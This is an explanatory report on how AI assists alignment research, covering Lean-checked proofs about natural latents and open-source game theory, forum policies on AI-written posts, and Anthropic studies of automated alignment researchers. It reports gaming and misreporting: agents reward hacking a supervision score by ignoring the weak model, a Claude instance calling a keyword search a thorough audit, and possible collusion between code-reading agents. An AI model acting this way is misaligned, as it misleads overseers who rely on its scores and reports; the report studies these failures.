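$$A(r_i, d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

Here $A$ is how well direction $d$ fits researcher $r_i$, $S$ is the set of directions already chosen, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalises similarity to the closest direction in $S$. When everyone got their best-fitting direction, the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. Choosing directions with the penalty reduced it to 0.608 while keeping 99.9% of the fit score.

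The fit matters because researchers can't simply swap topics. When Xu and colleagues scored directions against the wrong researchers in the pilot with 24 researchers, the average fit score fell from 0.765 to 0.594, mainly because those researchers would have found the directions harder to carry out and understand.

A funder or a training programme such as MATS could try this, and teams could spread out automated researchers in a similar way. It is the most promising remedy for a whole field. But a language model scored the fit, and the study didn't test whether researchers would take up the directions or get better results from them. The program can also choose only from ideas the model has generated, though researchers' own ideas could be added to the pool.

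## How useful is AI in the mathematics of agent foundations and learning theory?

Agent foundations is mostly mathematics, but it aims to understand something in the world, namely agents more powerful than any that exist today. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he spends his time reading maths books, thinking hard, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He adds that people in the field are still working out the right mathematical objects to study.

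*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) introduces mathematicians to one of the field's open questions. Two programs read each other's source code, then each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of FairBot seem to face a circular problem, since each needs a proof about what the other will do.

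In fact they cooperate, because of Löb's theorem:

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \vdash \varphi$$

Here $\vdash$ means that a formal system proves what follows, and $\Box\varphi$ means that the statement $\varphi$ has a proof in that system. Let $\varphi$ be "both copies cooperate". If $\varphi$ had a proof, each copy would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so $\varphi$ would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $\varphi$.

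This FairBot might search forever. A more realistic version stops searching after checking all proofs of up to $k$ symbols. Two copies of this version cooperate once $k$ is large enough, but how large $k$ has to be is still an open question.

Learning theory studies what a system will do after training, given assumptions about the data and the learning method. Vanessa Kosoy and others want to use it to prove results about alignment. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory with heavy use of AI, says such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms. They don't exist for neural networks or any other learners that could plausibly produce human-level AI. Researchers don't yet know which assumptions about training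 would make a useful guarantee provable.

### Four jobs for an assistant

An AI system could help with these questions in four ways, which differ in how a person can check the result.

| Job | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a known result | Has anyone proved Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length? | Reading the paper |
| Proving a stated lemma | Two copies of FairBot cooperate if $k$ is above a given number | A proof, ideally in Lean |
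| Finding a counterexample | An opponent that exploits a newly proposed program | Running the two programs against each other |
| Choosing the definition | What should count as safe cooperation? | Human judgment |

Choosing definitions is the core of agent foundations, because researchers start with a worry about AI and have to find the mathematics that expresses it. Tests of AI theorem provers skip this step. Zhang and colleagues point out that such tests supply the formal statement and measure only the search for a proof.

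Suppose a researcher starts with the vague idea that AI agents who can read each other's code should be able to cooperate safely. She turns it into a formal statement, that there is a program $p$ with these two properties:

$$p(p) = C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for every } q:\; p(q) = C \Rightarrow q(p) = C$$

Here $p(q)$ is what $p$ does when it faces $q$, and $C$ means cooperate. In words, $p$ cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

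CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, byte for byte. An AI assistant could prove in a few lines that two CliqueBots cooperate and that no other program can get CliqueBot to cooperate. The proof would be correct, and Lean would accept it. But CliqueBot defects against a program that does exactly the same thing with different formatting, so the theorem shows almost nothing about cooperation between agents built by different companies.

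The researcher could repair the statement by requiring $p$ to respond to what its opponent does, however the code is written. FairBot meets that requirement, but the original theorem about it allows an unlimited search for proofs. *ModalAgents* (2026), by Anson Berns, formalises programs of this kind in Lean with no limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalises the version with limited resources and claims to be the first to do so. Both formalisations can be correct, but only the second covers programs that have to stop searching.

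Even a theorem about realistic programs might not describe something desirable. Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can't detect. Mathematically, this collusion is no different from the cooperation the researcher had in mind.

A researcher can test a definition against clear cases, and an AI assistant can suggest many of them. But someone has to notice that CliqueBot is an objection to the definition, even though it formally counts as a success.

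Experiments might provide another check. One reader of Altair's post argued that most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the world and that only experiments show which parts do. This reader considers people and current AI models agents to some degree, so a theory of agency should make predictions about them. Altair thinks experiments on current models wouldn't help, because those models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. Another reader defended him by listing ideas that began with thought alone, including Turing machines and information theory. AI could make experiments easier to run, which could help researchers test definitions if the critic is right but would do little for Altair's field if he is right.

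### From "garbage" to two months of results

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, reported that language models were more useful for writing code than for his own research. Their code might be junk at first, but he could keep pointing out problems until it worked. When he asked about the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, he got "garbage". The answers enthusiastically agreed with him and repeated his points, and any reasoning they added was usually wrong.

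The contrast puzzled him, because both tasks involve turning ordinary language into something formal. He thought a shortage of training data might be part of the reason. He also suggested that models help beginners more than experts, and that he might be worse at programming than at safety research. He had mostly used models older than Claude 3.

One of his proposals was to connect language models to theorem provers. *What comes with cheap math?* describes him working this way by mid-2026. Over two months, he and Berns used AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, to study trust between logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The hope is that such a model can show when people are justified in trusting an AI.

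Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but he hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He asked AI whether they formalised what it had claimed, and worked through the ordinary-language proofs himself. This exposed large gaps several times, and he expected there were more. His questions worked well for finding errors, but they can't establish that the remaining Lean statements are right, because only the AI had compared them with its claims.

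Demski says human judgment is needed to check whether the Lean code matches the written explanation, whether the explanation matches his intuition, and whether the intuition matches reality. Lean checks none of these, and he warns that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions.

Demski couldn't say with confidence that he had worked faster than he would have without AI. He had a new sense that he could keep making progress, but he had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results and expected to need at least two more to write a rough draft in his own words. He already knew of faults in the model that no proof would fix. For example, it doesn't account for self-fulfilling predictions.

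### A failed proof and its replacement

John Wentworth and David Lorell have a more complete result. They study variables that different observers would probably adopt as concepts. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. Either reading alone is enough to estimate the temperature closely, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one reading from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like the temperature in this example a natural latent.

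They have two definitions. In the looser, "stochastic" one, the total error of a candidate $V$ for two observations $X$ and $Y$ is

$$S(V) = I(X;Y \mid V) + I(V;Y \mid X) + I(V;X \mid Y)$$

where $I(A;B \mid C)$ is how much $A$ and $B$ reveal about each other to someone who already knows $C$. The first term is small if $V$ accounts for what $X$ and $Y$ have in common. The other two are small if one observation reveals nearly as much about $V$ as both together. However, $V$ can still contain irrelevant noise, such as the result of a coin flip. The stricter, "deterministic" definition rules this out:

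$$D(V) = I(X;Y \mid V) + H(V \mid X) + H(V \mid Y)$$

Here $H(V \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $V$ that remains after seeing $X$.

This measure of uncertainty is a choice. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* takes "approximately determined" to mean that this remaining uncertainty is near zero, and cautions that other definitions may not be equivalent. Suppose $X$ predicts $V$ correctly 99% of the time, and otherwise $V$ takes one of $2^{1000}$ equally likely values. About 10 bits of uncertainty remain, even though most people would say that $X$ nearly determines $V$.

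Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Formally, there is a constant $K$ such that, for every distribution of $X$ and $Y$ over finitely many values, some function $G$ of $X$ and $Y$ satisfies

$$D(G) \le K \cdot S(V) \quad \text{for every } V$$

In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published what they thought was a proof, with a constant of 9. They wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected the result to be foundational for basically all their later work on the subject. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that a supporting lemma was false because it relied on an approximation that breaks down when certain probabilities shrink towards zero. Both pairs had seen numerical counterexamples and had at first taken them for computing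 errors, so the people involved could accept a wrong proof without AI.

In one attempted repair, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* redefines error using a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. It proves a version of the lemma under that definition, but leaves open whether the measure is the right one. An exchange with a language model also helped the pair prove another lemma. In early 2026, they still found language models most useful for finding known facts. The models occasionally completed a technical proof by combining a few of those facts, but were almost always useless for anything new.

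In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof after about a month of trying different ways to have language models state and prove the theorem in Lean. The proof gave a constant of 1,771, and he hadn't gone through its inner workings carefully. Other people used their own models to reduce the constant to below 7, and one of them showed that it must be greater than 2.

The successes don't show how often this approach works. Another person had spent about two weeks on the same problem with Claude Fable and given up, because the model kept finding flaws in its argument and fixing them.

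### How the wrong theorem could have passed

Swapping two phrases in the theorem would have made it nearly worthless. The theorem requires one constant that works for every distribution. If the Lean file had instead stated that every distribution has some constant that works, the proof would have been easy, because the constant could be as large as necessary for each distribution. The two versions sound similar in English, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

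One reader used AI models to check that the Lean statement matched the intended theorem, and it passed. If that had been the only check, people would have been relying on AI to judge whether the right theorem had been proved. But another reader had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, before Lorell published his proof, and then used Lorell's files to prove that version. This is much stronger evidence that Lorell's statement is right.

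A later extension shows that human review isn't always enough. Someone used GPT-5.6 to prove a bound for any number of observations, and was satisfied with the statements and definitions after looking them over. He later noticed that the proof covered weak natural latents, which he hadn't intended. A weak latent must be recoverable from the remaining observations when any one is left out, whereas a strong latent must be recoverable from any single observation.

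These requirements are the same with two observations but can differ with three. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, let $X_3$ record whether they match, and let the latent be the pair $(X_1, X_2)$. Any two observations reveal the whole latent, but any one alone leaves one bit of uncertainty. He then extended the proof to strong latents.

AI also helped to rule out a more ambitious theorem. One researcher wanted a deterministic latent that explained at least as much of what $X$ and $Y$ share as the stochastic one, while keeping the remaining errors within a constant factor. A reader who said the mathematics was beyond them posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let $X$ be a fair coin and $Y$ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Let $V$ reveal $X$ in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. The last two terms of $S(V)$ add up to about 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that explains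 as much has at least 0.47 bits in the corresponding terms of $D$, a hundred times more. This ratio grows without bound as $V$ reveals $X$ less often, so no constant works.

The researcher agreed that this version was false and was already looking at a weaker one. He also said he had spent a lot of tokens on a problem he didn't consider particularly important to the wider research programme.

### What AI can do in mathematics at large

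In August 2025, it was not yet clear whether GPT-5 could contribute to research-level mathematics, so Sébastien Bubeck tested whether it could reproduce the main theorem of a recent paper on convex optimisation (*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, 2025). By May 2026, Kearns and Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. That is good news for learning theory, although the person writing the sketch has already chosen what to prove.

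In summer 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of Astra on ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. It reported solutions costing less than $2,000 each and published Lean formalisations with them. As Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

AI also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The formulas in the counterexample meet the conjecture's condition but send three points to the same place, so nothing can undo them. Anyone can confirm this with some algebra. When a programmer gave the counterexample to a range of models, seven confirmed it, but five rejected it despite working through the calculation. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that a single counterexample is much less of an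 achievement than a proof would have been, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

These problems were all precisely stated. So were the ten research-level questions in First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to solve them with AI (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). According to Anthropic (2026), the organisers stressed that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

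In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), the mathematician Aaron Pixton estimates that language models speed up his research by no more than about 15%. They write code to compute examples in a fraction of the time he would need, and they find papers that a keyword search would miss. But these tasks never took up much of his time. By Amdahl's law, even if models did 13% of his work instantly, he would be only 15% faster. He is limited mainly by his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has thought about the mathematics.

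He finds models good at checking whether he has missed something simple, such as an easy counterexample or a standard proof. He has to write out the problem in full and may wait up to three hours for an answer, but writing it out often clears up his confusion anyway. He considers models poor at explaining papers because their summaries can leave out essential conditions.

Pixton has had little success using AI on hard problems. In one case, a model produced a four-step proof using an approach he had suggested. The first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand and repair them, then replaced them with a better argument of his own. He thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

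He also finds that models have more trouble with open-ended problems, such as finding a good formula for something, than with proving or disproving a given statement. His account covers one person's work in pure mathematics, but agent foundations has more of these problems.

Resolution is nevertheless betting that alignment theory can use much more automation, because proofs are better than experiments at filtering out false progress. It says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove. It plans to rely on experienced people for that judgment and to test its theories with experiments. Those theories will simplify real AI systems, so even a formally proved result could fail to describe them.

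## What has AI-generated writing done to the alignment forums?

Wentworth and Lorell developed their theorem largely in forum posts, where readers found errors and improved the result. Much alignment research first appears this way, on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (whose posts also appear on LessWrong) or the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. No journal reviews the work beforehand. Readers vote on posts and criticise them in the comments, and moderators decide which newcomers may post. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the site reviews every new user's first submission and publicly lists the ones it rejects.

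The alignment forums depend on people being willing to read posts by strangers, and clear prose used to help them decide which to read. Suppose 40 of 100 new posts are worth reading, and 90% of the good posts but only 20% of the bad ones are well written. A reader who opens only the well-written posts finds 36 good ones and 12 bad ones, so 75% are worth her time. If AI makes 90% of the bad posts well written too, she finds 36 good ones and 54 bad ones. Only 40% of the posts she opens are then worth reading, the same as if she had chosen at random.

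Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, describe posts that look worth reading but are mostly repetition, with at most a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Vasco Grilo commented that people can skim such posts and move on. Skimming works for plainly bad posts, but recognising these takes some close reading. If a post takes two minutes to generate and 50 people each spend four minutes on it before giving up, it wastes more than three hours of their time.

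The burden of AI-generated writing falls first on moderators. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a moderator said the site was getting four or five AI-written post submissions a day and that they were much worse than the rest. Some come from people whose chatbot has convinced them that they have made a breakthrough. Moderators tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user, so they relied on style to spot AI text, which was already getting harder.

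### From a minute per 50 words to automatic labels

LessWrong's 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for everything, and left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least a minute of work per 50 words. Authors could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

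Under the policy, authors were also supposed to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. LessWrong's moderators later admitted that this was in practice a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. They replaced the policy in March 2026. The EA Forum introduced its own rule in May and changed it in July.

| Rule | What counts as AI writing | What happens to it |
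|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2025 | Any text from a model | New users can't post it; others must edit it and vouch for it, or put it in a labelled section |
| LessWrong, March 2026 | Text a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human text a model substantially edited | The author puts it in a labelled block; the site automatically rejects posts that score above a detector threshold |
| EA Forum, May 2026 | Text a model drafted or redrafted | The author discloses it at the top of the post |
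| EA Forum, July 2026 | Text the detector Pangram classes as AI-written | The site labels the post partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written |

Both forums let authors use AI for research and feedback without labelling it. LessWrong also exempts code and light editing, and its moderators draw the line for light editing somewhere between changing a few individual sentences and rewriting several in a row. If an author develops an argument with a model and then writes it up in her own words, the text counts as human. She can keep a useful term the model suggested, but not whole phrases.

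The EA Forum's disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Tremlett and Francis explain that some people disclosed too much, adding notes when they had only used AI for research or hadn't used it at all. Others made low-effort AI text look more careful than it was by adding a note claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. Tremlett had wanted disclosure to place a small burden on AI drafting, but the burden fell on honest authors. Readers also complained about having to read a disclaimer before the post began.

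The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide who needed to disclose, and had found it remarkably accurate. They now use it to label posts, with broad bands so that the labels don't depend on exact scores. They expect to miss some posts with a small amount of AI text. Authors can dispute a label, and can see it in advance by saving a draft. The preview is fair to honest authors, but it also lets others hide AI text by editing until the label disappears.

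### Text as testimony

The main argument for LessWrong's current policy comes from a 2025 essay by the forum user TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Readers can't check most of what other people tell them, such as expert opinions or accounts of what someone observed, so they treat it as an assertion. A person who asserts something implies that she believes it, that she came to believe it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that she will answer questions about it. She also stakes some of her reputation on it. Someone who posts text that a model wrote makes none of these commitments.

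Suppose the researcher in the deception project writes that she read 100 transcripts and found the trained seller truthful rather than vague. Readers depend on her having read them. They may ask for the most doubtful case, and if she turns out to be wrong, they will trust her less next time. If a model added that claim while tidying her draft, readers will trust a check that perhaps nobody made. The MATS fellow caught Claude doing something similar when it described a keyword search as a thorough audit.

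Readers also need to know where a claim came from. TsviBT imagines David judging Alice based on what Carol and Bob tell him, when both got their information from Eve. David thinks he has two independent sources but has only one. Two forum posts that repeat the same model's view of an alignment method could mislead readers in the same way.

TsviBT also argues that people rarely have a good reason to post AI text. If it says something surprising and the poster hasn't investigated, she doesn't know it well enough to publish it. If she has investigated, she could write something better herself. If it says nothing surprising, nobody needs it. The claim that she could write something better is the weak point, because someone can understand a result thoroughly and still explain it badly.

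LessWrong's moderators object to AI text because someone other than the author produced it, whether or not TsviBT is right that there is no mind behind it. They compare it to plagiarism, which takes credit from someone else and also misinforms readers about what the author believes. They distrust AI editing for the same reason. A model can change the meaning by adding a qualifier or swapping a word, and the author may not notice. Cotton-Barratt, who has had Claude redraft his fiction, similarly thinks models are least likely to help when he needs to convey exactly how sure he is of something.

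Testimony matters less when readers can check a claim themselves, as they could with Claude Opus 5's counterexample about natural latents. It matters much more for most claims about what an experiment means, because those are harder to check.

### Neel Nanda's dictated posts

Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft and gives the audio to Google's Gemini, along with samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. Under LessWrong's new definition, this seemed to count as text written by a model and edited by a person. He thought he would have had to label several of his widely read posts, including a guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, and that readers would have taken the label as a reason to skip them. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

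Nanda suggested letting authors choose from a range of tags showing how much AI they had used. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that calling a post half AI-written wouldn't restore its value as testimony. Authors on the site often write that something surprised them or felt wrong, and a reader of a mixed post can't tell which of these reactions the model made up. Nanda then proposed a statement that the author stands by the text as much as if they had written every word. Habryka said this was roughly his actual standard, but that he didn't trust people to judge whether they met it, since even some well-regarded users had judged wrongly.

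Habryka settled Nanda's case by treating transcription as a separate use that the moderators hadn't considered when they wrote the rule. Light editing of a dictated draft doesn't need a label. He also said Nanda's posts didn't strike him as AI writing, and they all scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Raemon, another moderator, worries more about AI text damaging the site's culture but also accepted workflows that begin and end with a lot of human involvement.

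This result is sensible, but it doesn't follow clearly from the written definition, which depends on how the author produced the text. The moderators judge mainly by how the text reads and by the detector's result. Established authors can ask for a ruling, and Habryka offered to check heavily edited posts before publication. A newcomer who works the same way is less likely to know about these options.

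### Writers working in a second language

One reader of LessWrong's 2025 policy had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, a test of academic English, but still used a model to check grammar and technical terms. The reader supplied the ideas but couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look AI-written, and argued that such a rule uses language to keep out good ideas from other cultures.

A moderator conceded that non-native speakers had gained something from AI that native speakers hadn't, and found it sad that they couldn't use it freely. But the moderator argued that an exemption would require investigating who qualified, when moderators were already spending too much time on submissions, and that many readers would give up on the text anyway. One non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint, saying it was better to risk a few grammatical errors or ask a person to check the draft.

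Since then, both forums have allowed more AI help with language. LessWrong counts correcting grammar as light editing, and Tremlett and Francis recommend it. An author who can write a rough draft in English is therefore mostly fine, but one who writes in another language and has a model translate the whole post would probably still need to label it.

### If only the ideas matter

Some EA Forum users think it doesn't matter who wrote the words. Dawn Drescher pointed out that busy senior researchers sometimes talk through their ideas and let junior colleagues write them up, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. Brad West argued that the labeling rules focus on the wrong stage, because they require a label from someone who checks every claim and goes through many drafts with a model, but not from someone who restates an AI's mistaken reasoning in their own words.

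West is right that the labels miss this, because they show who did the writing, not who made the judgments. For example, LessWrong's moderators featured a post about solar storms that was researched partly with AI. A commenter later reported that an expert had found its plasma physics mostly wrong. One moderator then accepted that the post probably had more errors than he would have wanted, but he thought its main point held up and that blaming AI was a mistake. Under the current rule, a post like this needs no label if a person wrote the words.

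The moderators' answer is mainly practical. They can't check every argument in every submission, and in their experience, people who can't write well usually can't tell whether a model's text is good either. Readers who want a model's view can ask for it themselves. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, an earlier piece on the writer Gwern's website, instead proposes judging a text by whether a person has improved it before posting. That test is closer to West's concern, but moderators can't tell from the finished post whether anyone improved the text.

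Nick Laing, another EA Forum user, thinks the quality of the ideas is only half of what matters. He also wants to know that he is talking to a person, and he finds AI prose too similar from one piece to the next. He says votes can show whether readers liked an argument, but not whose words they were reading. People who read the forum only for the arguments have no reason to share his preference, so the two sides may never agree.

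### What the detectors miss

Epoch AI tested Pangram and two other detectors in June 2026. Pangram didn't flag any of 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it caught all 297 passages that leading models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style after seeing five of the author's passages, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations overall and 25% of those in scientific writing. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing.

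Gemini also sees samples of Nanda's writing before it works on his drafts, so his scores of 0.0 are weak evidence about how much of the wording is his. He says most of it is, which is plausible for a dictated text, but that claim rests on his testimony.

Finding no errors in 495 passages is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. A forum that received 500 human-written posts a month could wrongly flag three of them. The EA Forum would give those posts a misleading label that the author can dispute, while LessWrong would reject them.

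Epoch AI's human writers were also well known, so the test provides little evidence about newcomers or people writing in a second language. In a smaller check on more ordinary writing, the detector rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human, according to *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*.

Neither test included text that a person and a model had written together, which the forums argue about most. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, a critic reports that Pangram classified the same passage of such text differently depending on what surrounded it. The EA Forum's broad bands reduce the effect of small errors in the score but wouldn't fix this inconsistency.

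SocArXiv, an online archive for social science papers, has refused to rely on detectors. Its director, Philip Cohen, says the archive stopped taking new papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical research on AI in society. The pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and allow time to write a policy. The policy leaves decisions to human moderators, because the archive doesn't want a technological arms race with people who submit AI text. An alignment forum couldn't copy the pause, because nearly all the research it publishes is about AI.

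### Has discussion become worse?

No published study seems to have compared the quality of discussion on these forums before and after AI writing became common. Users' impressions differ. One daily reader of the EA Forum said a stream of long, vague AI posts from new accounts had made the site much worse and was drowning out real newcomers. Another user, who works over 60 hours a week, said hostility to AI writing had put him off sharing ideas he had no time to write up alone. If both are right, the forum is getting more empty posts and missing some good ones.

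Moderators have seen far more submissions than anyone else, and they consistently report that AI-written ones are worse. Tremlett and Francis say that fully AI-written posts are overwhelmingly likely to be poor or off-topic. But people notice AI text most easily when it is bad. In March 2023, a LessWrong user experimented by posting an AI-generated piece on Wittgenstein and the idea behind natural latents, and the piece received some upvotes. Readers also value posts by the researcher Jan Kulveit, who has credited Claude with writing some of them. These examples show that AI-written posts can succeed, but they don't show how often this happens.

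The EA Forum's moderators could run a better test by hiding the automatic labels from a random half of readers for a few months, then comparing how long each group spent on AI-written posts and how they voted. That would show whether the labels save readers time and whether they turn readers away from posts they would otherwise have found useful.

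## What happens when the AI also chooses the ideas?

When AI agents choose what to try, researchers can test whether the agents' research ideas are any good, which the forums' labels don't show. Four teams ran such experiments in 2026. Two gave the agents a fixed score to improve, and the other two left the agents to decide more for themselves what would make a good result.

### One score and nine copies of Claude

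In April, Anthropic tested agents on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called the performance gap recovered (PGR), came from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

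Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers ($P_{\text{ceiling}}$). If the strong model gets 65% after training on the weak model's answers ($P_{\text{trained}}$), the PGR is 0.25.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored each idea, then reached 0.97 after another five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, including model training.

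The comparison is uneven because two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours, and they worked on existing methods while the agents could try anything. The agents' extra hours may explain much of the difference, but the main advantage of using agents is that extra hours are cheap.

The agents found their methods on a set of chat tasks. The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). The second-best worked on mathematics (0.75) but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also warns that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with.

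Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions hurt. When Anthropic prescribed a workflow of proposing, planning and then coding, the results got much worse, because the workflow kept agents from running small tests before committing to large ones, as they did when left to themselves.

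Some agents also raised the score without making any progress on supervision, which researchers call reward hacking. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak model. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. Because the score had risen as intended, someone had to look at the method to see that the score no longer measured supervision.

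### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a larger Anthropic study. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this loop:

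1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and picks a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change once it has results.
3. Another model checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes on a shared forum for the other agents to build on.

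Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give $(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.43$, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

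The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance, and the figure for deception was 82%. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that, despite the improvements, the trained models followed instructions less well for all ten behaviours. For five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Their check on general ability used so few questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

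A higher leaderboard score also didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues had another AI hold open-ended conversations with some of the trained models and rate their worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). For deception, the model trained with the winning method was rated 5.7, and one trained with a method from the middle of the leaderboard was rated 5.4. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, so they leave open whether methods in the top half of the leaderboard make models any safer than those in the middle.

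In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of AI safety experience proposed 30 training methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the distance, compared with 10% for the best human idea.

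The human researchers submitted descriptions of their proposals for the organisers to implement, and could not revise them afterwards. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the human result was the best of between one and seven. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would have let the researchers see their scores and try again.

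### Why the human ideas made no difference

In a better test of human direction, Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

Giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each arrangement. Teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods than teams sharing one, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. Teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

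This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a lot. The August agents may have converged on whatever scored well on the leaderboard, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the April agents also had a shared forum. The August result is more reliable for the task studied, because it comes from repeated runs, while the April result comes from a few versions of one experiment.

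The human ideas may have made no difference because the agents would have thought of them anyway. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach. The agents in both sets of runs could read the same survey of the literature, which people had mostly written. Chen and colleagues say their comparison tests only whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but they ran each version only once.

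The human proposal for deception also included a check that the model didn't start hedging more, even though the score wouldn't directly reward this check. A model that stops stating its beliefs can look safer while being less honest, which is also the concern with the vague seller in the deception project.

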